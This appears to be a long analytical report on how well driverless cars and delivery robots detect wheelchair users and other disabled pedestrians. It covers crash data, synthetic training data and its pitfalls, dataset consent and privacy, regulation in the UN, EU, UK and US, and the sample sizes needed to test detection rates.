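To make this estimate, they first had to work out how many wheelchair users had died. The federal database of fatal crashes, which relies on police reports, identified 185. A search of newspapers found 107, of whom 37 were also among the 185. If the two sources are independent, the share of the newspaper cases that the database identified, about 35%, should also be its share of all such deaths. With a small correction for sample size, the total is

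(185 + 1) × (107 + 1) / (37 + 1) − 1 ≈ 528

with a 95% confidence interval of 409 to 647. The sources may not be fully independent. If a death that attracts reporters also leads the police to write a fuller report, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The researchers also left out people whom newspapers described as using "scooters", because some of these were recreational scooters or mopeds.

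The researchers found 252 of the 255 separate deaths from the two sources in the database, but 67 of those records had no mention of the wheelchair. Crash reports can therefore record at least this one kind of mobility aid, but the people who fill them in often leave it out. CityLab's *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* notes that reports of nonfatal crashes have the same problem.

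The 36% figure doesn't adjust for age. More than half of wheelchair users are 65 or older, and older people are more likely than average to die as pedestrians whether or not they use a wheelchair. The table applies the general population's pedestrian death rates to the number of wheelchair users in each age group, calculated from Kraemer and Benton's estimates.

| Age | Wheelchair users' rate per 100,000 | General rate per 100,000 | Estimated deaths of wheelchair users | Deaths expected at the general rate |
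|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–49 | 3.10 | 1.63 | 106 | 56 |
| 50–64 | 2.60 | 1.89 | 166 | 121 |
| 65 and over | 1.85 | 2.42 | 256 | 335 |

After adjusting for age, the overall difference nearly disappears, with about 530 estimated deaths compared with about 510 expected. A difference remains for men: among those aged 30 and over, there were an estimated 416 or so deaths, 44% more than the 289 that general rates would predict. Women who use wheelchairs had a lower death rate than women in general, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. All these estimates have wide margins of error.

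The rates also measure deaths per person, not per trip. If wheelchair users cross fewer roads than other people, the rates could understate how dangerous each crossing is for them.

In 76% of the crashes, the crash reports showed no sign that the driver had braked or swerved. John Kraemer, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Majority of car-pedestrian deaths happen to those in wheelchairs, often at intersections* (2015), said that earlier research suggested wheelchair users "may be less conspicuous to drivers", but that the study wasn't designed to find the cause. (The headline is wrong, since wheelchair users accounted for roughly 1.5% of pedestrian deaths.) Roads probably contributed too. Of the fatal crashes at intersections, 39% happened where there was no traffic signal, stop sign or other control, and 18% where there was no crosswalk.

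There is also some evidence that people pay less attention to wheelchair users in pictures. Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026), in *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, tracked the eyes of 1,272 people online and found that they consistently overlooked people with reduced mobility compared with other groups. The participants were judging scenarios about autonomous vehicles, not driving, so the result may not carry over to the road. The researchers also write that autonomous vehicles often have difficulty recognizing wheelchair users, but they cite a 2019 report on disability and AI for this claim and didn't test any vehicles themselves.

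### Robots on sidewalks and robotaxis on roads

Late detection matters little for sidewalk robots because they move slowly. At 6 kilometers per hour, a robot travels about 0.8 meters in half a second. But a stopped robot can also put someone in danger. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a street toward a curb ramp where a Starship delivery robot had stopped. She said the ramp was her only way onto the sidewalk, so she was stuck in the road as the traffic light changed. The university paused the robot trial.

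Nothing in Ackerman's account suggests the robot had failed to detect a person. It was waiting to cross at the one spot a wheelchair user needed, which is a failure of route planning. More training images of wheelchairs wouldn't necessarily have helped, but a rule against waiting on ramps would have. A more recent case is harder to classify. In a video from West Hollywood in September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot moves into the path of a man on a mobility scooter and stops, and the two collide. The robot may have misjudged the scooter's speed, or it may have stopped because it had detected the man and had no better plan.

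Robotaxis have had perception failures, but no one has tied them to disability. In October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, misclassified the crash as a side collision, and dragged her about six meters as it pulled over. An engineering review for Cruise found that a camera had captured her legs but the software hadn't tracked them. Someone lying partly under a car is an extreme case of a body in an unexpected position.

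In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they emerged and braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6. If Waymo's account is right, better detection wouldn't have prevented the crash, but driving more slowly past the school might have.

### Why commercial cars may do much better

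The detectors in published tests work from single camera images, while most robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar works in the dark, and radar measures how fast an object is approaching. Suppose a camera has the miss rates from DiverSim, lidar misses 5% of both wheelchair users and people on foot, and radar misses 20% of both. If the failures are independent, all three sensors miss 0.5% of wheelchair users and 0.3% of people on foot, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 0.2.

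A car can also stop for a wheelchair without recognizing it as one. *Implications for Bicyclists and Pedestrians*, by the North Carolina campaign group BikeWalk NC, points out that developers can program a car to avoid any human-sized object in the road, whatever its class. On this view, the bodies missing from camera datasets matter little for the most basic task, not hitting people.

The injury record supports this argument. Waymo reports 13 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers over 127 million miles, too great a distance for luck to be a likely explanation. Even if its cars were three times as dangerous to wheelchair users as to other pedestrians, wheelchair users would still be about four times safer around them than the average pedestrian is around human drivers. Disabled pedestrians could therefore benefit from having more robotaxis on the road even if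 the cars were less safe for them than for others.

But an average this good could also hide a total failure for a small group. Suppose that wheelchair users make up 1.5% of injured pedestrians, the same as their approximate share of deaths. If Waymo's cars were 13 times safer for everyone else and no safer at all for wheelchair users, the rate of injuries compared with human drivers would be

0.985 / 13 + 0.015 = 0.091

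The cars would still have 11 times fewer injuries overall. Few people would notice the difference between 13 and 11, and if the crash reports didn't mention wheelchairs, nobody could trace that difference to its cause.

Having several sensors also doesn't guarantee that failures are independent. Uber's test car had cameras, lidar and radar, which detected Herzberg, but the software that combined their data then failed. Any car that brakes for unclassified objects has to ignore some of them, such as steam and plastic bags, and the rules for what to ignore may work less well for unusual shapes. Some companies, including Tesla, rely on cameras alone. Extra sensors can measure where a person is and how fast they are moving, but not whether they will need to stop halfway across the road.

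### The London trials

Uber made 15 self-driving cars available to passengers in London on September 3, 2026, each with a safety driver. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), the artist and programmer Joseph Wilk objects that the technology often mistakes wheelchairs for bikes. The X-World experiment found the same confusion in a research program, but the article has no test results for the London cars. Rua-Mae Williams of Purdue University also questions whether self-driving cars can recognize wheelchairs on the road.

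The campaigners' other concerns are mostly about passengers. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London worries that disabled people will lose drivers' help with ramps and luggage, but calls it "an exciting prospect" that a driverless taxi couldn't illegally refuse a guide dog, as some drivers do.

The trial is too small to show whether the cars are safe for disabled pedestrians. If each of the 15 cars drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 550,000 miles in a year, compared with the nearly 200 million that Waymo has reported. Human drivers in the United States injure about 76,000 pedestrians a year, according to figures that Kraemer and Benton cite. They drive roughly three trillion miles in that time, so they injure one pedestrian for every 40 million miles. City streets are more dangerous than that average, but the cars would probably go a year in London without injuring a wheelchair user even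 if they were worse than human drivers at detecting wheelchairs.

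## How can missing people be added without misrepresenting them?

The most reliable way to add a missing group to synthetic data is to record people who belong to it. Recording is slow and creates privacy risks, so developers are tempted to use substitutes such as hand animation, hired actors and text prompts. These can help, but somebody who knows how the group moves has to check the results.

### Four sources of movement

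One way to add missing people is to record them. For *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, the researchers watched a training session for first-time users of running prostheses, then planned the recordings with two prosthetists. The six participants ranged in age from their teens to their sixties. The recordings captured details that an outsider might not think to include. People with above-knee amputations climbed stairs and squatted differently from people with below-knee amputations, and people often shifted their weight to the intact leg when they stood up from the floor. But among participants with a single amputation, the dataset has only one person for each combination of side and level, so researchers can't use it to separate the effects of the amputation from personal habit.

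An animator working manually can make a figure's hands meet a wheelchair's wheel rims and keep a cane's tip on the ground, contacts that automatic methods often get wrong. The DiverSim team animated its wheelchair user this way. The movement is only as accurate as the animator's knowledge, and Anny's artist-made bodies have the same weakness.

Hired actors can quickly supply natural-looking, full-body movement, but they tend to exaggerate what an audience would notice. Yu and colleagues studied the Carnegie Mellon clips of younger people walking as if old. They found that the knees bent unevenly, which isn't a sign of age, and that their greatest bend was about 20 degrees more than in normal walking. They recommend that anyone who still wants to use actors first measure how older people walk, then check the actors against those measurements.

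*Generating movement from text* is the cheapest method and the hardest to trust. *MotionPCM* (2025) compares three programs on the prompt "a person walks with a limp leg". One exaggerated the limp, another left it out, and the paper's own program produced what its makers judged a reasonable limp. The comparison doesn't show whether that limp resembles the walk of someone with a particular injury. More training data helps only if it includes the people who are missing. *Kimodo* (2026) trained its program on 700 hours of motion capture from 170 people, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, but balancing the sexes doesn't give a program examples of limping.

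Checks on generated movement can introduce their own bias. For WheelPose, Huang and colleagues generated three versions of each movement, and a member of the research team picked the most realistic, partly by judging whether they could perform it themselves. The wheelchair users who later rated the clips saw only the versions this person had picked.

Developers can also combine methods by recording a few people and generating variations. *Wearable-informed generative digital avatars predict task-conditioned post-stroke locomotion* (2025) does this with a physics simulation of the pelvis and legs, using 162 clips of healthy walking and 21 of walking after a stroke. This seems the most promising approach for atypical gait. However, 21 clips can cover only a few of the ways a stroke affects walking, and an animator would still need movement for the arms and trunk.

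### The objection to simulated disability

Disability researchers have long objected to non-disabled people standing in for disabled people. Morris (2019), in *AI and Accessibility*, notes that simulating disability is generally not recommended, partly because it produces different data than disabled people would. For example, someone who has been blind for years is far more skilled at getting around than someone who has just put on a blindfold.

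Imagining disabled people can be as misleading as imitating them. Morris describes a project that needed sample sentences for people who speak through a communication device. The researchers asked online workers what they might say if they were disabled, and got lines such as "Who will drive me to the doctor's office tomorrow?" Actual users also want to talk about their interests and hobbies. A designer who imagines a disabled pedestrian could similarly produce someone slow, frail and always accompanied.

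Another objection is that simulation excludes people. *VIP-Sim* (2025), which presents a vision impairment simulator for designers, acknowledges that leaving disabled people out for convenience can be disrespectful. It describes simulation as most useful early in a project, before changes become expensive.

A third objection is that exercises such as spending time in a wheelchair fail to improve attitudes to disability and can leave participants feeling helpless, according to *‘Disabled joy is resistance’*, a review of research on prejudice. *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* describes the evidence as equivocal. Either way, this objection hardly applies to synthetic humans, because nobody has to pretend to be disabled when a computer generates the figure. The objections about accuracy and exclusion still apply.

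Huang and colleagues reply that synthetic data can give wheelchair users a way to "shepherd" what a machine learns, and that it should accompany real recordings, not replace them. The wheelchair users who acted as raters in their project had limited control, since they didn't choose the movements or direct new ones. In *Cripping AI* (2026), Tang, Lin and colleagues criticize this common arrangement, in which disabled people supply data or late feedback but have little influence over how developers collect, interpret and use the data. Huang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators guide the generation in future.

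More control wouldn't produce a single body that is correct for everyone. Huang and colleagues interviewed two amputees. One thought the digital skeleton should adapt to an artificial limb, while the other wanted each user to decide whether to include the limb.

Disability organizations have had more say over still images. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with a Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments and two organizations for people with dwarfism, one in Kenya and one in the United States.

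1. Each organization chose 400 real photographs of its community and described what mattered in them.
2. The researchers turned 100 of the descriptions into prompts and gave them to three image generators, which made 300 images per community.
3. A representative of each organization rated the images from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers trained a model on the ratings to predict how that organization would rate a new image.

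The models agreed with the organizations' ratings significantly better than standard image-quality measures did. One community supplied fewer ratings, and its model was unreliable.

An organization of wheelchair users could do the same with videos of people crossing streets. But its members may reasonably prefer pictures of confident wheelchair users in good chairs, while a car also has to detect someone slumped in a worn-out chair with shopping bags on the handles. For training data, the organization's most useful power would be to reject caricatures and ask for people the developer had forgotten.

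Even with that control, synthetic people can't replace real participants in a safety test. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool for interface designers, similarly offers simulation as a way to inspect a model's assumptions, not as "surrogate participation". Testing a detector on synthetic wheelchair users can reveal failures, but a detector that passes may still fail on real people.

### Why one wheelchair user isn't enough

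If a simulator has one wheelchair and one sitting animation, changing the person's face and clothes captures few of the differences between wheelchair users. Chairs can be manual or powered, and X-World's detector did much worse on types of chair it hadn't seen in training. The people differ too. Three of WheelPose's 13 raters didn't have full use of their arms, shoulders and hands, and one of them used shoulder straps and a high-backed chair. Treviranus's friend, who pushes himself backwards with his feet, would need a different animation.

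People who use the same mobility aid also disagree about where they can go. In *Passable for Whom?*, Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) analyzed a survey of 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters, manual wheelchairs or motorized wheelchairs. Each person looked at the same 50 photographs of sidewalks and answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether they could get past. At least 80% of an aid's users gave the same answer in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid. (Fifty photographs and five aids make 250 combinations, not 260, but the share is about 14% either way.) Among cane and walker users, a person's general tendency to answer yes or no explained more of the variation in answers than the photograph did.

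The survey measured people's judgments of barriers, so it is more relevant to how synthetic people should behave than to how they should look. At the same broken slab, one wheelchair user might carry on along the sidewalk while another goes around it in the road. If a simulator sends every wheelchair user along the same route, a driving program won't encounter both. The survey doesn't show that wheelchair users look too varied for a detector to learn from one model.

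### How many to include

Developers also have to decide how often each group should appear. They can copy real-world proportions, include every group equally or oversample rare groups. Connected Automated Driving's *Inclusive Simulator for Diverse Synthetic Pedestrian Data Generation* (2024) reports that DiverSim uses equal proportions.

Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 in 200 pedestrians and a developer generates 100,000 figures. The table's third column divides the wheelchair users among 20 types, such as four kinds of chair combined with five ways of moving.

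| Sampling choice | Wheelchair users | Examples of each type | Probability given to an ambiguous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world proportions | 500 | 25 | 9% |
| Ten times the real share | 5,000 | 250 | 51% |
| Equal shares for five groups | 20,000 | 1,000 | 83% |

Real-world proportions give 500 wheelchair users but only 25 examples of each type, which is very few. Equal shares solve that problem but leave only 80,000 figures for everyone else. The extra figures also have to differ from one another, because 20,000 pictures of the same chair would not represent any other chairs.

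The last column shows how oversampling can cause false alarms. Imagine a blurry outline that matches 20% of wheelchair users and 1% of other pedestrians, so it is 20 times as common among wheelchair users. A program that has learned the proportions in its training data would calculate

odds of a wheelchair user = 20 × (share of wheelchair users) / (share of everyone else)

With real-world proportions, the odds are 20 × 0.005 / 0.995, or about 0.1, which is a probability of 9%. With equal shares, the odds are 20 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 5, which is a probability of 83%.

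Among 100,000 pedestrians on a real street, 100 wheelchair users and 995 other people would have this outline. If the program labels someone a wheelchair user whenever the probability is above 50%, it would miss all 100 after training on real-world proportions. With either kind of oversampling, it would recognize the 100 but also label the other 995 as wheelchair users.

Mislabeling a person on foot as a wheelchair user may do little harm, perhaps making a car wait longer than necessary. Detecting a person where there is none is worse, because the car may brake suddenly and be hit from behind. WheelPose's program detected a person where there was only an empty wheelchair.

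Developers can keep most of the benefit of oversampling without all the false alarms. They know how much they oversampled, so they can convert the odds back. For equal shares, they multiply the odds by (0.005/0.995) / (0.2/0.8), which returns the probability to 9%. They can then choose a threshold based on how bad each mistake is. If missing a wheelchair user is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should respond whenever the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%, so it would respond at 9%. Neural networks follow training proportions only roughly, so developers would have to check the correction on real recordings.

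Tests need a different mix of people than training does. With equal numbers from each group, developers can measure each group's miss rate with similar precision, then weight the results by real-world shares to estimate the overall rate.

### A traveling studio

In Issues in Science and Technology, Sloane, Jacobs and Moss propose sending trucks with motion-capture equipment to towns across the United States. Local schools, employers and community organizations would announce each visit. Volunteers would say whether others could use their data for purposes such as athletics, animation or surveillance. In return, they would receive a copy of their recording and a short animation.

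The trucks would save people a trip to a distant laboratory, but an open invitation is an inefficient way to find rare groups. If 10,000 people visited and 1 in 200 used a wheelchair, the trucks would record 50 wheelchair users. A truck also has little room for walking or turning a wheelchair. Taking portable cameras to rehabilitation centers and disability organizations would probably produce more useful recordings for the money.

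Sloane and her coauthors acknowledge that such a collection could become a "honeypot" for thieves, or help somebody build products that identify or endanger the volunteers. The risk is greater for people with rare disabilities. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, removes or blurs details until each record matches at least k − 1 others. Morris warns that this may not work for small disability populations. If the dataset listed sex and one of seven age bands, the 50 wheelchair users would average fewer than four per group, and adding a diagnosis would make many of them unique. Removing the diagnosis would protect them but make the recordings less useful. Even without labels, an acquaintance might recognize someone by an unusual gait.

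Sloane and her coauthors cite as a precedent sign-language researchers who paid deaf contributors and let them review, edit and delete their recordings. Deleting a recording from the dataset doesn't remove what a company's model has already learned from it. They also suggest that local governments could help manage the data. Local governments are close to residents, but many also run police forces that might want the data for surveillance, so volunteers would need an independent body to enforce their choices.

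Licenses are another way to control how images are used. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped three disability organizations write terms for their own image collections. The organizations started from standard Creative Commons licenses and added clauses on permitted uses, restricted sectors and respectful representation. They still worried about how to monitor and enforce the terms. Once a collection is public, its owners may never find out which companies have trained on it.

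Two alternatives put an institution in charge of the data. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data on behalf of the people in it, though Choksi and colleagues note that EU law doesn't currently let people transfer some of their rights, including the right to erasure, to a trustee. In a data cooperative, the members decide together. For recordings of rare disabilities, approving each user seems safer than publishing the files. The running-prosthesis dataset is shared this way, which is necessary because age group and sex alone are enough to tell its six participants apart.

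### Who handles disability inside AI companies

Even good data won't help if nobody at a company has the job of using it. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at one large technology company. The company had accessibility rules, written mainly for screens and apps, and a separate responsible AI review, which usually focused on race and gender. Both could miss problems with how AI treated disabled people. One manager described an accessibility problem that no team would take on as a "hot potato".

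One interviewee had worked with a team whose software detected humans in images and video. The team had compared the software's accuracy across gender, skin tone and age, but seemed confused when the interviewee asked about disabled people or people with bodily differences.

Interviewees often struggled to include disabled people even when they wanted to. One team aimed for 10% of its participants to have a disability of any kind, which meant two people in a study of 20. Approval for another project took so long that the team moved on without doing the research. A data scientist excluded unintelligible speech recordings from an analysis after a colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Discarding jittery motion-capture recordings risks excluding disabled people in the same way.

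Much of the work that did happen was voluntary. One manager spent six months informally covering accessibility on a new product before the company found more resources for it. Such efforts can disappear when people change jobs or the company reorganizes.

The interviews come from a single company and mostly concern generative AI, so they don't show how makers of cars or robots divide the work. They are still a reason to ask those companies who is responsible for testing on disabled people, and whether that person can delay a release.

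### Safeguards that work for any body

Some protections don't require a machine to have learned from every kind of body. The simplest is to brake for any solid obstacle, but this works only once a person is in the car's path. A car that relies on this rule alone may approach too fast when a wheelchair user is waiting at the curb.

The car can also be programmed to drive cautiously when a detection is uncertain. Suppose the software gives a 60% probability that someone is a cyclist and a 40% probability that they use a wheelchair. The car would then choose a speed that is safe in both cases, rather than planning only for the cyclist.

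Maia and colleagues built a program that handles uncertainty in a similar way, but for judging sidewalks rather than driving. It labels a sidewalk "passable" or "blocked" if it is confident enough, and "depends on you" otherwise. With each kind of error limited to an average of 5% of all scenes, it gave a definite answer for 27% of them, or 42% after learning from eight of the person's own answers. But when it answered "passable", it was wrong 11% of the time for cane and walker users and 29% of the time for scooter users. An average limit on errors can therefore leave one group much less protected than others, so a carmaker would have to check its own limits for each group.

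Forecasts can also allow for many speeds instead of assigning each person to a type. Riaz and colleagues acknowledge that the five character types in ARCANE-PedSynth simplify a continuous range of mobility and behavior. If a forecast allows for any speed from zero to 2 meters per second, someone who has just stepped off the curb could be anywhere in the first six meters of the road after three seconds. The car should treat all of that space as possibly occupied, then narrow the forecast as it measures how the person is moving, while still allowing for a sudden stop.

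A car that expected everyone on the sidewalk to step out at any moment would move very slowly through a busy city. Once the car has stopped for someone, though, waiting until they have left its path has little downside, and the software doesn't have to predict how long they will take.

These safeguards suit machines meant to keep away from people. A care robot can't avoid the person it lifts out of bed, so its makers still need accurate data on bodies like that person's.

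## Who requires developers to test on a full range of bodies?

Regulators generally require makers of driverless cars to show that their cars are safe for other road users, but let them choose which road users to include in their tests. Crash-avoidance tests are more specific, but the main American and European ones have used only two pedestrian bodies, an adult and a child.

### The UN and EU rules

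In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a "global technical regulation", also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Adoption didn't make either text binding on developers. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the first on July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United States voted for the second. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of such a text, or gives written notice of why it can't.

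The draft global regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system pose no unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers have to argue this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global text sets no single performance threshold. In a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on safety cases, safety management and monitoring after sale.

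A manufacturer could therefore include miss rates for wheelchair users in its safety case, and an approval authority could ask for them. The evidence can come from simulation as well as test tracks and roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. A simulator with only one wheelchair could therefore help a car get approved. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers how to judge whether a simulation is credible. It would be a natural place to ask which bodies a simulation includes, although the guidance can't create new obligations.

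Regulators have debated who counts as an "other road user". In May 2026, an expert from the organization Sentient Futures asked them to add animals to the definition, and some other experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would interpret the term to include those who can't be expected to react predictably to traffic, "such as children and animals". A companion proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would add children and animals to the guidance's examples of objects that matter for safety. Neither proposal's summary mentions blind pedestrians who can't see a car's signals or people who can't move out of the way quickly.

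The EU also has its own binding regulation for approving fully automated vehicles, from 2022, which requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risks to occupants and other road users. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complained in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* that the draft didn't systematically include wheelchair users and that its tests focused mainly on other vehicles. Both criticisms concern the draft, so they don't establish what the final tests cover.

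EU definitions are inconsistent too. A 2019 road safety directive, quoted by an expert group on urban mobility, EGUM, defines vulnerable road users as non-motorized users, "in particular, cyclists and pedestrians", plus riders of powered two-wheelers. Read literally, this leaves out people in electric wheelchairs. A negotiating text for a separate vehicle safety law, published by the Council of the European Union in 2019, includes a proposed introductory clause that would have named wheelchairs. An older EU directive on transport technology, quoted in BSI's *Vulnerable road user*, does name people with disabilities or reduced mobility. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Vulnerable road user (VRU)* (2025) adds people using mobility scooters. Naming a group in a definition is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to test on that group.

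### Britain and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Before granting a permit for an automated passenger service, an authority must also consider whether the service would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled people. This may help people who can't drive, but it doesn't require a test of whether the vehicle detects them in the road.

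The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standard and updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists emergency responders, remote assistance and behavior after a crash among the guidance topics, but not pedestrians or disability, though the list may not be complete.

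The Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy is also non-binding. In her summary of it in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026), the lawyer Kara Fischer mentions disability when describing research on making automated buses accessible to riders. Fischer adds that states keep their authority over licensing, registration and traffic law. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. According to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*, the conditions attached to an approval can matter as much as the legislation. A state might use a condition to ask for detection results by group, but setting its own performance standard could conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle safety.

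Developers can also follow UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020 that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Like the UN rules, it is built around a safety case and sets no pass mark for detecting pedestrians.

### Two mannequins

The US standard for automatic emergency braking is binding and much more concrete. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires most new cars and light trucks built from September 2029 to brake for a pedestrian without the driver's help, at speeds from 10 to 73 kilometers per hour. Tests take place on a dry track, in daylight and darkness, and the car must not touch the mannequin. The standard lists adult and child mannequins, but no wheelchair or other mobility aid.

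The list is so short partly because US law requires NHTSA to state its vehicle standards in objective terms, so it can't just require cars to detect everyone. To add a wheelchair user, the agency would have to specify the chair's size and shape, how it reflects radar and how it moves.

Euro NCAP, a European program that awards safety ratings to new cars, isn't a regulator, but manufacturers design cars with its tests in mind. The pedestrian braking tests it used through 2025 had two targets with moving legs, one the size of an average man and one the size of a child of about seven. The adult walked at 5 kilometers per hour or ran at 8, and the child ran at 5, while the stroke survivor in the earlier example walks at 1.8 kilometers per hour. A car could earn full marks in those tests without encountering a target that was seated, very large or slow.

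### The EU AI Act and robots

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that is sufficiently representative. In the version passed in 2024, this requirement doesn't apply directly to cars. The European Commission only has to take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The 2024 version of the Act can apply directly to robots, because it treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component of a machine that needs an independent assessment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, including later deadlines, so a robot maker's duties depend on the amended text. Even where the data rule applies, it requires data to be "sufficiently representative" without specifying how many wheelchair users are enough.

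Robot safety standards rely on risk assessment. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, calls for makers to consider differences in the physical condition of users and other people nearby. This duty goes further than the contact limits for industrial robots, but it is weaker than a duty to measure those differences.

### What the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund recommends

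In a 2022 brief for the fund, Moura recommends that datasets identify disabled people accurately and include a variety of disabilities, ages and ethnic backgrounds. Moura also recommends that developers think carefully before deleting "outliers", because disabled people are often among them. The brief calls for external auditors to examine both datasets and algorithms, and for the results of dataset audits to be made public. Moura wants the audit panels to include disabled people, but doesn't think the people at risk should have to prove that an algorithm is biased.

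The brief also calls on developers to involve disabled people from the start, including those without technical credentials, and to collect data on curb cuts. It calls for crash dummies that represent people with disabilities. It opposes using synthetic data in place of better real data, but this does not rule out using synthetic wheelchair users to supplement real recordings.

Some of these aims conflict. Measuring how often a system fails to detect wheelchair users requires labels that identify them, but the brief also warns that such data can expose people to discrimination and surveillance. Testing on volunteers who consent to the labels would avoid much of this conflict.

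The brief's proposal to make algorithms public and interpretable where possible seems less useful for pedestrian detection. Moura acknowledges that detectors commonly use neural networks that nobody can fully interpret. An auditor can measure how often a detector misses people without understanding how it works, and a company is more likely to accept such an audit than to publish its code.

### The case against detailed mandates

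Detailed rules can be out of date by the time they take effect. The UN negotiations took five years by NHTSA's count and roughly ten by Sidley's. Regulators can also choose the wrong numbers. In ETSC's *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, campaigners objected that the draft EU regulation assumed unrealistically low speeds for pedestrians and cyclists. A single speed can't suit everyone, since raising it would cover joggers better but do nothing for people who cross very slowly.

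Consumer programs can adapt faster because they don't have to wait for legislation. Euro NCAP's *Vulnerable Road User (VRU) Protection* lists at least eight versions of its braking protocol for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and Euro NCAP could add a wheelchair target.

Another objection is that manufacturers will train their systems to pass the test. NHTSA ran into a similar problem while writing the emergency braking standard. In tests with a braking car ahead, some vehicles did well at both ends of a range of conditions but were inconsistent in the middle. The agency therefore reserved the right to test at any value in the range. Honda complained that this implied an infinite number of tests, and NHTSA replied that manufacturers could choose how to certify their cars.

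A regulator could treat bodies the same way by announcing that it will test with wheelchairs without saying which ones. If it named them, cars might learn to recognize only the official target, much as X-World's program did better on familiar wheelchairs.

The most serious objection to requiring these tests is that regulators should judge cars by whether they hurt people. A company might improve safety more by making its cars slow down near schools than by raising their detection score for children. But a good average safety record can hide a failure for a small group, especially when crash reports don't mention mobility aids. NHTSA could require that detail in the permanent crash-reporting rule it is drafting. Congress could also require it, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists changes to data reporting among the options for Congress.

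These objections are good reasons not to dictate a company's training data or rely on one official dummy. They are much weaker reasons not to require a company to measure and report how well its cars detect each group, because the company could still choose its own sensors, data and methods.

### What an adequate test would take

Suppose a tester counts encounters, each of which is one person crossing in front of the car. The car misses the person if it hasn't detected them by the last point at which it could stop. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

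(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show that a miss rate is below 1%, the tester therefore needs about 300 encounters without a miss for each group. Small tests prove very little. In NHTSA's research on braking for a car ahead, one vehicle passed the hardest test in all five trials, a result compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

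Requiring a perfect score would also fail many good systems.

| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 300 encounters |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A car that misses one person in 200 meets the 1% target, but it would fail this test 78% of the time. A fairer test would allow a few misses and include more encounters, about 475 if one miss is allowed. The tester has to choose the rule in advance, because adding encounters after each miss until the car passes would make the result meaningless.

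Repeated images of one person don't count as independent encounters. If a camera takes ten images a second and a crossing lasts five seconds, six crossings produce 300 images. When images from the same crossing tend to succeed or fail together, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of images per crossing and r is the correlation between them. With r at 0.5, the 300 images are worth 300 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 12. Even with no misses, the upper bound would be above 20%.

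The same formula applies when volunteers cross more than once. If 30 wheelchair users each cross ten times, at different distances and in different light, and r is 0.1, their 300 crossings count as about 158 independent ones. That gives an upper bound of 1.9%, which may be a reasonable compromise for a group that is hard to recruit.

A test with eight groups and a comparison group would need 2,700 encounters, or about 68 days at 40 a day. A robotaxi company could afford that. The volunteers' safety needn't depend on the software, because the car can be parked or driven by a person while the detector runs.

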